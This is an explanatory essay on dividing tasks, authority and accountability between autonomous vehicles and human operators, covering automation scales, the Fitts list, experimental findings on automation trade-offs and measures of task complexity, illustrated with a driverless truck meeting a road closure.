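# Dividing responsibility between autonomous vehicles and human operators: task complexity, operational tempo and operator training

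## What is being divided: tasks, authority and accountability

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft, ship or military vehicle that can carry out some or all of its own operation without a person continuously at the controls. Nearly all of them still involve people, who may sit on board, watch from a control room, plan the journey, or give guidance when the software cannot handle a situation. Anyone in such a role is an operator. Engineers call the assignment of a system's functions to people, machines or both "function allocation", and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) debated it long before self-driving cars were on sale. How functions should be divided depends largely on how complex the task is, how fast events come, and what the operator's training covers.

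Take a driverless truck hauling freight along a motorway at night. A road crew has just closed the carriageway ahead. No sign announces the closure and no map shows it; there is only a van parked across the lanes, a couple of cones, and a worker waving a torch. Somebody or something now has to settle the following:

- whether the shape ahead is an obstacle at all
- whether it means that the whole road is shut or only a lane
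- when to brake, how hard, and where to stop
- whether the torch means "stop" or "come through slowly"
- whether the truck may cross a solid line to get round the van
- which other route to take, and whether the truck's software can cope with it
- whether the load should still go tonight
- who warns the traffic behind, and the company's next truck an hour back

These decisions allow very different amounts of time. At 90 km/h the truck covers 25 metres a second. If its sensors detect the van at 200 metres and it needs 100 metres to stop, it has to start braking within four seconds, whereas the decision about whether the load goes tonight can wait half an hour. The time between when a decision is needed and when it is too late is the time budget. Four seconds is hardly enough to connect a person in a distant control room, let alone explain the scene to them.

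### Three meanings of responsibility

Being responsible for the truck can mean doing the task, having authority or being accountable. Doing the task means carrying out the sensing and physical work, whether by person or machine. Authority is the power to make a decision take effect. Accountability means having to answer, legally or professionally, for the outcome.

Suppose the truck stops in time, and its software then plots a path round the van along the hard shoulder. Company rules forbid the truck to leave the marked lanes without permission, so it sends the plan to an employee in a control room, who looks at the camera images and approves it. On the shoulder, the truck hits a generator that the crew left in the dark. The software did the driving, but the employee had the authority, since the truck would have stayed where it was without approval. Accountability is still open, and a court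 could hold more than one party to account. The employee may have approved the plan without looking properly, the company may have supplied a poor camera view, or the manufacturer may have fitted sensors that miss dark objects. Without the permission rule, the truck would have followed the same path into the same generator, but the employee would have had no say in it, which removes most of the case against them.

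A person can be accountable for a task while doing very little of it. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Authority can also be separated from performing the task, as it is in the five degrees of ship automation defined by the certification body Bureau Veritas. Its table, reprinted in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), has one column for who holds authority to make decisions and another for who initiates the action. At degree A1 a human has both roles. At degree A2 the system initiates the action, but a human must confirm the decision and can reject it.

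Writers can seem to disagree more than they do when they don't distinguish the three meanings of responsibility. In *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, a paper on future air taxis, Sato, Politowicz and colleagues expect people eventually to do no more than assist highly automated aircraft, and place the "locus of responsibility" for safe operation with the automation. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the safety engineer Koopman says that claiming a vehicle's computer is responsible for safety decisions is "accountability laundering", because a computer is not a legal person and owes no duty of care to anyone on the road. These views can both be right, since Sato and colleagues are mostly discussing which party executes the flight, and Koopman who answers for it.

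There is still a dispute over whether remote staff who advise robotaxis are responsible for safety. According to Koopman, the industry's position is that they are not. He traces this position to a 2023 best-practice document stating that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as driving. The document comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an association of self-driving technology companies. Koopman argues that the software sends a question only when it is not confident enough to act alone, so the answer changes what the vehicle does. A person whose answer changes what a vehicle does on a public road, he argues, ought to take due care in giving it. He adds that judging the colour of a traffic light, a common example of remote assistance, is itself part of driving.

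Koopman's argument requires only that a remote employee's wrong answer can contribute to a crash. The industry could fairly reply that a wrong answer does not lead directly to a crash, because the vehicle keeps checking for pedestrians and other traffic whatever the employee tells it, but this reduces the contribution without eliminating it. Koopman also limits the operator's blame, arguing that some jobs make mistakes inevitable and that it is unjust to scapegoat the operator for a system whose basic plan of operation was unsafe.

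### The people involved

What separates one human role from another is mostly what the person has to notice, and whether anything prompts them to notice it.

| Role | Must notice | Must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Everything on the road that bears on the next few seconds | Steer, brake and accelerate from inside the vehicle |
| Remote driver | The same, through cameras and a data link | Steer, brake or accelerate from a distance |
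| Supervisor | Unprompted, that the automation is about to go wrong | Intervene in time |
| Remote assistant | The vehicle's request, and whatever in the scene bears on it | Supply information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself |
| Dispatcher | Whether vehicle, route and weather are fit for the trip | Send the vehicle out, or hold it back |

The supervisor and the remote assistant may have identical desks and screens, but only the supervisor fails at the job by not reacting when the truck heads for the van without slowing. The remote assistant's job is to respond to requests, and none arrived. The control-room employee who approved the path along the shoulder was a remote assistant.

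SAE International, the engineering society whose vocabulary most regulators and carmakers use, added "remote assistance" and "remote driving" to its terms only in 2021. In *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an SAE International interview, one of the people behind the revision counted this among its more important changes. Koopman thinks the resulting argument over "assistant" versus "driver" is the wrong one. He lists six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version: people operate equipment, supervise it, decide or approve when the system sends a request, respond to incidents, stand by, or maintain it. He uses "operator" more narrowly than usual, only for someone who runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering.

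The scheme is most useful for splitting the remote assistant into two roles. The first chooses between stated alternatives, as in "Is that light red or green?" The second handles incidents, as in "What do I do now?", which may need open-ended problem-solving, including a call to the police or to a crew who can drive out to the vehicle. Our truck could produce either kind of request, depending on whether its software has a plan to offer. Koopman also includes the people on standby, whom the SAE scale does not cover, though a fleet with too few of them will leave its vehicles waiting. His six roles do not include a separate one for dispatching vehicles.

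Sato and colleagues divide the work differently, into three jobs for air taxis. A person who controls an aircraft can move its control surfaces. One who manages aircraft assigns flight paths but cannot fly them directly. One who assists leaves even the tactical plan to the automation and steps in when something fails. The assistant also monitors passively, and so counts as a supervisor in the table above. The same job title can therefore cover opposite duties, and a company's statement that its staff "only assist" is of little use unless the company also specifies who has to notice trouble.

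### Three scales

The oldest of the common scales comes from under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, chiefly their manipulator arms and sensors, and ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. The list has circulated in several wordings. The American Bureau of Shipping's version, as the National Academies reprint it, comes to this:

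1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects to.
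10. It makes all decisions and acts, ignoring the person.

An operator's silence stops the action at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6, whether the operator agreed or was busy with another vehicle. Designers can blur the two levels without meaning to. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for uncrewed naval boats with a mode called "human-approved execution", in which the system acts after explicit approval or after a visible countdown runs out. The countdown gives the operator a veto, which is different from requiring approval. An operator who is accountable for "approved" actions would want to know whether they had approved an action or the countdown had run out.

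A single level of automation also cannot describe a vehicle that automates some parts of a decision more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the naval boats, Van Tuijn and colleagues first designed two interfaces, each with one fixed level of automation, and asked two naval experts to try them as a scenario went from calm to acute threat. Neither level was best in every situation. The team then designed a mixed version, in which the software gathers and interprets sensor data largely on its own and ranks possible actions, which the operator can overrule. Routine manoeuvres to keep the boats apart go ahead automatically, while safety-critical or escalatory actions go through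 the approval mode. The team reports that two further experts who evaluated this version also preferred different levels at different stages. Four experts are too few to support claims about performance, but their responses show that people who know the work can find a uniform level awkward.

The third scale, SAE International's standard *J3016* (2016), is the one most people know. It sorts driving automation into six levels by who performs the dynamic driving task and who performs its fallback. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to whatever is on the road. *J3016* excludes "determining whether, when and where to travel" from this task. The fallback is the response when a relevant failure occurs or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, areas) for which its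 makers designed the automation. A person or the automation either continues driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue. A vehicle in this state can still be a hazard, for example if a truck stops in a live lane at night.

The current descriptions of the levels, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), come down to this:

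| Level | Who drives | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
| 1 | The person, with support for steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The person, who supervises while the system handles both steering and speed | The person |
| 3 | The system, under defined conditions | The person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | The system, under defined conditions | The system |
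| 5 | The system, in all conditions in which people can drive | The system |

Level 3 creates a role that the other levels lack, the fallback-ready user. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this person need not drive while the system is engaged, but must be receptive to a request to intervene or to a relevant vehicle failure, respond in good time, and determine whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. At Level 4, the system takes over that last duty entirely. Under the SAE text quoted in *Dynamic driving task fallback*, from the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy, a system does not qualify as Level 4 if it can automatically reach a minimal risk condition in only some of the circumstances that require it.

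On the SAE scale, our truck is at Level 4 from the depot to the closure and along the shoulder. It has no single level on Sheridan and Verplank's list, because the level depends on the decision. Braking for the van is at level 7 or above, since the software acts and people find out later. The path round the van is at level 5. If the software then offers three detours and a dispatcher picks one, that choice is at level 3. In the four-stage model, the machine acquires the information for the path round the van, machine and person both analyse it, the person makes the final decision, and the machine acts. A company would publicise the SAE level, but it gives the least information about what happened that evening.

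SAE acknowledges limits to its levels. A level belongs to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one vehicle can show several levels in a single trip. A person's role is set by the feature's design, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver and is neglecting the job. SAE also states that the document is not a safety standard. Koopman argues that a level reveals very little about how people are involved, since features advertised as Level 4 have relied on manual driving in testing, remote advice and incident crews. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, argue that the levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities, and that a fixed level suits real driving badly because the right amount of automation may change within one trip. They propose adaptive automation, in which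 the machine's share of the work changes during operation.

Ship autonomy scales also have gaps. The four degrees of the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, depend partly on where people are. The second and third both describe a remotely controlled ship and differ only in whether seafarers are aboard. Bureau Veritas's table lists "system" at all four stages for both of its top two degrees. These degrees differ in whether the human is always informed of the system's actions or only in an emergency, which matters a great deal to anyone accountable for the ship.

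These scales describe a division of work that someone has already chosen. They cannot determine which division is right, and a higher number does not mean a better one. Parasuraman and colleagues come closest to offering advice, since they present their model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate. But their criteria for choosing come from outside the model's four stages: the automation's effect on the operator's performance, its reliability, and the consequences of a wrong decision. An older approach divides the work according to what people and machines are each good at.

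### Complexity, tempo and training

A task's complexity depends on how many elements it has, how strongly they interact, and how uncertain they are. The closure is complex in all three respects. What the torch means depends on where the van stands, which affects whether the solid line still applies, and the worker may not know that nobody is in the cab. Difficulty, unlike complexity, depends on who is doing the task. Most people find it easy to read a stranger's wave but hard to judge the gap to the van to within a few centimetres, while the reverse is true of most software. Complexity and difficulty are easily confused. Halin and colleagues define the complexity of a driving environment as the share of a driver's resources that safe driving would demand there, which is closer to difficulty. Their point that counting objects is not enough holds under either definition, since a group of pedestrians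 chatting on the pavement may add less complexity than one pedestrian walking towards a crossing. They consider measuring complexity accurately an open problem.

Operational tempo is the rate at which events require decisions, relative to the time available for each. Speed is only one of the things that affect it. A truck at 90 km/h on an empty motorway may need no decisions for an hour, while a delivery robot at walking pace in a crowd needs one every second or two. Tempo affects operators through workload, the share of their attention and time that current tasks take up, and through situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A remote assistant who has just connected to the truck's cameras has almost no situation awareness and has to build it before giving a useful answer.

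When one operator looks after several vehicles, tempo also depends on each vehicle's neglect time, which is how long it can run acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a vehicle before leaving it again. Together, the two largely determine fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle at once.

Training is what an organisation has deliberately taught an operator and checked that they can do. Experience is what the operator has happened to encounter on the job. An operator can have a lot of one and little of the other. A remote assistant who has answered a thousand requests about double-parked vans may never have seen a worker with a torch, while a new colleague may have rehearsed exactly that in a simulator last week. A company that counts only hours on shift would send the truck's request to the more experienced assistant.

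## Giving each function to whoever does it better: the argument and its limits

In 1950 and 1951, ten American psychologists tried to work out what people and machines should each do in a future air traffic control system. They visited control centres, questioned controllers and pilots, and studied the plans for new equipment. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), compared what people did better with what "present-day machines" did better. The comparison became known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), and most writing on function allocation still starts from it.

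Engineers who take the list literally reason like this:

1. Designers can split the work of a system into separate functions.
2. For each function, they can compare how well a person and a machine would do it, and the answer will stay true for long enough to build a system around.
3. They should therefore give each function to whichever does it better.

The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that moving one function to a machine leaves the person just as good at all the others. If it doesn't, choosing the better performer for each function separately may not produce the best system.

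For the truck at the road closure, this approach settles the easy cases. Nobody in a control room can brake for the van within four seconds, so the software should brake. A person is more likely to understand what the worker means by waving a torch, so the software should refer that question to the operator. The approach works less well for functions that neither clearly does better, and for the job left to the person once the software's functions have been assigned.

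### Do the strengths stay the same?

Fitts and colleagues credited machines with five strengths: responding quickly and with great force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes computation), and doing many things at once. Machines still have the advantage in all five, but people's advantage in the six areas credited to them has weakened. Sixty years after the original list, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) gave examples of what computers could by then do better than people, and the table draws on them.

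| Credited to people in 1951 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Overtaken for many purposes: radar and thermal cameras find objects in the dark that no driver could see |
| Perceiving patterns | Overtaken in many tasks: by 2011 computers could beat people at recognising faces and at lip-reading, in some conditions |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Partly overtaken: software can plan a path round an obstacle that nobody told it to expect |
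| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Storage overtaken outright, and recall in many tasks, such as answering general-knowledge questions |
| Reasoning inductively | Partly overtaken: machine learning draws general rules from examples |
| Exercising judgement | Disputed: statistical prediction competes with expert judgement, but many decisions involve more than prediction |

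The 1951 report warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and its headings refer only to machines of the day. Each entry in the list therefore describes how people and machines compared at that time. A truck company that divided the work according to what its software could do five years ago may be paying remote assistants to answer questions that the current software would get right.

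People's abilities also vary from one minute to the next, so a designer comparing people with machines cannot rely on a single figure for human reaction time. Fitts and colleagues report that a person in ideal conditions needs a little over 0.1 seconds to start moving a control after a signal. They contrast this with a study in which experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin. They presumably spent much of the extra time working out what was happening, as a remote assistant also has to do after connecting to a truck's cameras.

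A deeper objection is that designers should not compare people with machines at all. Jordan, whose 1963 article de Winter and Dodou quote, accepted the facts in the list but argued that comparing a person with a machine requires describing the person's work in a machine's terms. Once that description is exact, an engineer can generally build something that does the work better. The comparison therefore tends to favour the machine, and designers try to "design the man out of the system". Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, and that designers should ask how each could make up for what the other lacks.

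Fitts had reached much the same paradox by 1962. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could in principle build a device to perform it, so if engineers can't build one, that only shows how little psychologists know. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list avoids the paradox because it credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Machine learning has weakened that reply. Engineers now train software to recognise a pedestrian from examples, without an exact description of how people do it, so the lack of a description no longer prevents them from automating a function.

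### Can designers separate the functions?

Dekker and Woods (2002), also quoted by de Winter and Dodou, criticize the unstated assumption that a machine can take over one function from a person without changing anything else. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. In Dekker's words, exploiting a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often ones that nobody anticipated. For example, a driver who hands over the steering must now check it, and may be worse at checking than at steering. Dekker and Woods recommend that developers ask how to make automation a good team player instead of asking who does what.

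Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested how far a change to one task affects the others. Twelve pilots with an average of 1,183 flying hours each did three tasks at once in a simulator. They steered along a displayed path, watched five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and attacked targets on the ground. Steering and watching were always manual. Only the targeting changed:

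- In the manual trials, the pilot found the target, identified it as a cube, sphere or pyramid, chose the matching weapon and fired.
- With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot checked its choice and fired.
- With full automation, the computer did everything, including firing.

Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials, with a six-minute automated trial after each of the first two. One automated trial was partial and the other full, and Hancock varied which came first. An abnormal reading appeared about twice a minute and a target about once a minute. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated trial. To keep the pilots from ignoring the system during the fully automated trial, Hancock told them they would have to report afterward how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

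The pilots responded to abnormal lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation, a statistically significant difference. This task was not automated in either condition, but the pilots were slower at it when the computer did more of the targeting. Hancock's explanation is that with partial automation the pilots could look away from the targets, because no weapon could fire without their consent. With full automation the computer might fire at any moment, so they kept checking the centre of the display, away from the gauges at the side.

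The instruction to count correctly destroyed targets may have produced part of this effect, since it gave the pilots a reason to keep looking that a real crew might not have. Response times under either kind of automation did not differ significantly from those in the manual trials, and the sample was small. By contrast, according to Hancock's text, steering was best with full automation, next best with partial automation and worst with manual control. But the article prints average steering errors of 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, which would make automation worse. Either the ranking or the averages must be wrong, so the gauge result is safer to rely on.

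Hancock concludes that the pilot should keep the final decision to fire. The experiment supports this only in part, because it gives no basis for comparing half a second on the gauge task with a given amount of steering error. It does show that a designer cannot judge automated targeting by its effects on targeting alone.

### Designing for interdependence

If functions depend on one another, designers have to provide for that dependence as well as assign the functions. In coactive design, they do this by asking, for each piece of work, what each side must be able to see, predict and influence in the other. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review of 123 publications on function allocation, describes a similar idea in Boy's earlier work on automation in safety-critical systems: a person working with automated agents needs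 to know what they are doing, why, and what they will do next.

The truck's request to drive along the hard shoulder, for example, shows how a company can give a function to the right party and still divide the work badly. Under the Fitts approach, the company decides that a person is better at judging whether the shoulder is safe, and gives that judgement to a remote assistant. But the assistant cannot exercise it if the screen shows only a proposed path and an "approve" button. They need to know that the software has classified the van as a full closure, that its cameras cannot see well past the van, and whether the truck will stop by itself if something appears in the dark. They also need responses other than yes or no, such as "go, but at walking pace".

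De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity and teamwork are hard to test and do not give a definite answer about whether to automate a function. This criticism is fair for the looser versions, but listing who needs what from whom produces definite requirements, and a company can test whether its screens meet them. The company can write these requirements only after provisionally dividing the work, however, and it needs another method to make that division.

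De Winter and Dodou think the Fitts list still works, at least roughly. They concede that it leaves out fatigue, motivation, cost, the links between functions, and tasks that neither people nor machines do well. They defend it as a scientific theory, which has to be simple and general and is meant to explain how designers have already divided the work. They argue that it succeeds because in aircraft, robots and cars, machines mostly do the routine control, and people mostly do the diagnosing and planning. More detailed methods tend to cover only a narrow kind of problem, and researchers have often tried them only in the laboratory.

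However, a theory can predict how designers divide work without showing that they divide it well, and critics object that designers keep dividing it this way. The list is still useful as a first check because it quickly exposes allocations that one side cannot carry out at all, such as requiring a remote operator to brake within four seconds. Fitts himself was harsher, and in 1962 called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

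### When people get what is left over

Many designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, without comparing whether a person or a machine would do each task better. This approach, called leftover allocation, resembles the Fitts approach, and the two become harder to tell apart as machines improve. But Fitts and colleagues gave people the work that people do well, whereas leftover allocation gives them whatever machines cannot do, whether or not people do it well.

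Monitoring is the usual example. When a machine is nearly good enough to work alone, the designer adds a person to watch it. Fitts and colleagues called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping people alert. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, and pointed to the railways, where staff had long kept traffic moving while automatic equipment did most of the watching for collisions. They also wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, because activity keeps people alert and in practice. The foreword to their 1951 report predicts that some readers will disagree about how poor people are at monitoring. Cars at SAE Level 2, which the driver must supervise, use the arrangement they advised against.

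Leftover jobs also get harder as automation improves. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett said in a talk that an airline pilot flies by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight, and otherwise manages the aircraft and waits in case those skills are needed. "As the technology becomes more advanced, human tasks are becoming rare and more difficult," she said. *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), from the US transport department's Volpe research centre, summarises the talk. The same thing happens to the truck company's remote assistants. Once the software learns to deal with double-parked vans, the assistants get fewer requests, and those that remain, such as workers waving torches, are more difficult. They no longer have easy cases to keep them in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

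There is still a serious case for automating a great deal. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, note that carmakers automate driving mainly because human errors cause crashes, and every function taken from the driver removes an opportunity for error. They also point out that automation brings new errors through confusion, distraction, fatigue and misplaced trust in the system. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the person still has to step in, which could be every week for someone supervising the car or never for someone who is only a passenger.

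The nuclear regulator's staff found broad agreement in the publications they reviewed that designers should not automate everything they can. Most recommended a moderate level of automation, with machines gathering and interpreting information and people making the decisions. This advice is weaker for vehicles because the reviewers excluded research on driving, which they considered too different from running a reactor. It is also imprecise, because they count both level 5 and level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale as "moderate", although the machine acts only if the operator approves at level 5 and acts unless the operator objects in time at level 6.

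The reviewers give two reasons for the preference for human decisions. The first is that machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgement, but the publications they reviewed go back to the 1980s, so many of those assessments are based on software that no longer exists. The second is that people who make no decisions lose track of the situation, and this reason does not depend on how good the software is.

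### More automation helps until it fails

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as the machine's share of the work grows. They measured that share as a "degree of automation", using Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, which run from acquiring information to acting. The degree rises when automation extends to a later stage or does more within a stage. A truck that highlights a van on a screen has a low degree of automation, one that recommends a detour has a higher degree, and one that takes the detour without asking has the highest of the three.

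Johnson (2025) summarises the resulting trade-off in a paper on how people and machines work together. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people's situation awareness gets worse, and so does their recovery when the automation fails. Because the machine is handling more of the task, the operator has less to do but also knows less about what is going on when the machine stops handling it.

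Researchers disagree about how useful this finding is to designers. Kaber points out that individual experiments on levels of automation show inconsistent patterns. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to him, go further. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a fairly complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that studying their parts does not reveal, so researchers should study complex workplaces directly and draw principles from what they find. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replies that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens co-wrote both the four-stage model and the 2014 analysis, so he is defending his own work.

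Both sides can be largely right, because an average pattern across 18 experiments can be real and still poorly predict what happens in a particular control room. In Hancock's simulator, the better degree of automation depended on whether one judged performance on the steering or the gauges. Given the trade-off, designers need to test, on the system in question, how people recover from failures as well as how they perform on an ordinary day.

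Even a reliable estimate of the average effect would not settle how much to automate, because that depends on how often the automation fails and how bad the failures are. Suppose a further step of automation brings a gain *b* each time it works and an extra loss *c* each time it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. On average, the step is worth taking if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

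Suppose the truck company is deciding whether its software should choose detours without asking the dispatcher. Each good choice saves two minutes, but each bad one adds an hour because the dispatcher has not been following the journey and has to reconstruct it. The change saves time as long as fewer than one choice in 31 is bad. If a bad choice could send the truck under a low bridge, and the company counts that as a loss of 10,000 minutes, the limit falls to about one in 5,000.

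The company cannot treat *c* as fixed, either. If better software makes bad choices very rare, the dispatcher gets less practice at dealing with them, and each one may cost more. The company usually still benefits from better software, but less than it would expect from the falling failure rate.

### Authority without accountability, and the reverse

All of this concerns who performs a task well. A division of work can perform well on average and still be unfair to the person who has to answer for it. The usual principle is that authority and accountability should match, and the argument for it has three steps:

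1. It is unfair to hold someone accountable for an outcome that they had no power to change.
2. Formal authority gives a person that power only if they also have the information, time and skill to use it.
3. An organisation that makes someone accountable must therefore give them usable authority, or else make someone who has it accountable instead.

Never holding a system's designers responsible for its failures is unfair, and it also gives them less reason to prevent those failures.

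Hancock's fully automated trials deliberately gave pilots what he calls "responsibility without authority". They were supposed to make sure that the computer fired the correct weapons, but could not stop it from firing the wrong ones. Hancock predicted that this would raise their workload, but their questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload or mood. He suggests that the trials may have been too short for a difference to emerge. The argument for matching authority and accountability does not depend on stress, since it can be unjust to blame people for something they could not prevent, even if they felt calm.

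On the road the mismatch can arise suddenly, when the automation fails without warning and the driver becomes accountable for steering with no reason to think that they are doing it. Merat and Louw describe a driving simulator experiment with this kind of failure. Each participant drove twice. In both drives they had to read message signs along the road while the automation was on, and in one they also had to do a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure, there were significantly more lane departures in the drive with the search task, and participants took longer to regain control.

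The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator with little real control can take the blame for a crash, which protects the company and its technology. If the truck had failed to brake for the van, the remote assistant on duty would have had four seconds, no request on the screen and no brake pedal. If the company's manual had said that remote assistants were "responsible for safety at all times", investigators could still have blamed the assistant, even though that rule would not have made the truck any safer.

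Designers often cannot give the accountable person more authority. Nobody can lengthen the four seconds, so the software has to decide when to brake. A computer cannot answer for anything in court, as Koopman argues, so accountability has to go to the people who had authority over the arrangement, who chose the sensors, set the speed and decided that the truck could run at night with nobody on board. The assistant can still answer for smaller things within their power, such as approving the path along the shoulder without looking properly.

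Sometimes a designer has good reason to take authority away from the person who would normally be accountable. Merat and Louw suggest giving drivers less authority to take back control after the automation has been driving for a long time, because they may be drowsy or out of touch with the road. They also ask whether a car that is driving well should hand control to an impaired driver who requests it. If the manufacturer designs the car to refuse, it cannot also claim that the driver was in charge. It has to answer for how the car drives after refusing, although the driver may still have to answer for getting into the car drunk.

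## Task complexity: which decisions suit the machine and which need a person

Designers can assign simple, predictable decisions to the software and complex ones to people, rather than comparing people with machines function by function. This approach is harder to apply than to accept, because a decision can be complex in several ways, and some decisions that look simple turn out to be difficult when someone has to make them.

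### Measuring complexity

Much of the research builds on Robert Wood's *Task Complexity* (1986). Wood wanted a measure that described the task and left out whoever was doing it. He counted the separate pieces of information that each act in a task requires, which he called component complexity, and the constraints on the order and timing of those acts, which he called coordinative complexity. If act *i* needs *W*ᵢ pieces of information and has *r*ᵢ ordering relations with other acts, then

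component complexity = Σ *W*ᵢ, and coordinative complexity = Σ *r*ᵢ.

His third quantity, dynamic complexity, grows with the changes in both sums while the task is under way.

Holding the truck in its lane takes one act, steering, and perhaps two pieces of information (its position between the lines and its heading). Getting round the van takes 11 pieces of information and at least four acts. The driver, human or machine, has to recognise the closure (from the van, the cones, the worker and the missing sign), interpret the torch (from its movement and where the worker is looking), check the shoulder (for width, surface and objects) and pull out (allowing for traffic behind and the truck's own speed). These acts mostly have to happen in order. If a second worker appears and starts waving traffic back, the driver has more information to handle in the middle of the manoeuvre.

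The numbers depend heavily on how the analyst describes the task. Steering could count as one act or as hundreds of small corrections. A person takes in "a van across the road" as a single fact, but software has to classify thousands of camera pixels and laser returns to reach it. The counts are therefore useful mainly for comparing two tasks described in the same way. They also leave out uncertainty, which usually matters more for vehicles than the count does. The torch, for example, adds the same amount whether its meaning is obvious or unreadable. Donald Campbell's 1988 review added uncertain links between actions and their results, and Liu and Li (2012) collected ten dimensions of complexity, including ambiguity, novelty and unreliable information.

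A task's complexity is separate from the severity of an error and from the operator's workload. Lane keeping at motorway speed is simple, but getting it wrong can kill people, whereas a mistake in the complex task of planning the cheapest delivery round through a city festival wastes some diesel. A remote assistant who answers forty easy requests an hour is busy with simple work. Designers who confuse complexity with severity or workload tend to assign any dangerous decision to a person, even a simple one that software would get right more often.

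Wood's measure applies to one task at a time. For a whole mission, the best-known attempt is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which a working group convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing in 2003. It rates a vehicle on three axes:

- mission complexity, which covers how many subtasks there are, how they fit together, and how much planning and coordination they need
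- environmental complexity, which covers terrain, obstacles, moving objects, weather and the quality of communications
- human independence, which covers how often and for how long people have to step in, and how much they have to contribute

Analysts break the mission into subtasks, score them on each axis and combine the scores. A simpler version of the framework uses a scale from 0 (remote control) to 10 (full autonomy in the hardest missions and surroundings).

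Scoring vehicles on three axes improves on the SAE levels because independence in easy conditions is not enough for a high rating. A shuttle that circles an empty car park without help is highly independent but scores low on the other two axes. An army vehicle that crosses rubble and needs an operator every ten minutes may be the more capable machine. However, combining the scores can hide short periods of difficulty. Suppose our truck drives for ten hours, and an analyst rates its surroundings 2 out of 10 except for ten minutes at the closure, which rate 9. The average for the trip is 2.1, and a company that planned its control room around that average would have nobody ready for the ten minutes when the truck needs help.

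### Skills, rules and knowledge

ALFUS describes how much help a vehicle needs in given conditions, but not which decisions the help should cover. The usual starting point for that is a distinction that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983, after years of studying operators in industrial plants. He described three ways in which people control what they do:

- In skill-based behaviour, a practised person responds continuously and with little conscious thought, as an experienced driver does when holding a lane.
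- In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, such as stopping at a red light.
- In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored procedure fits, so the person reasons from their goals and from what they understand about how things work.

Rasmussen's categories describe human behaviour, and the same task can move between them as a person learns it. For example, someone taking a first driving lesson has to think about staying in lane.

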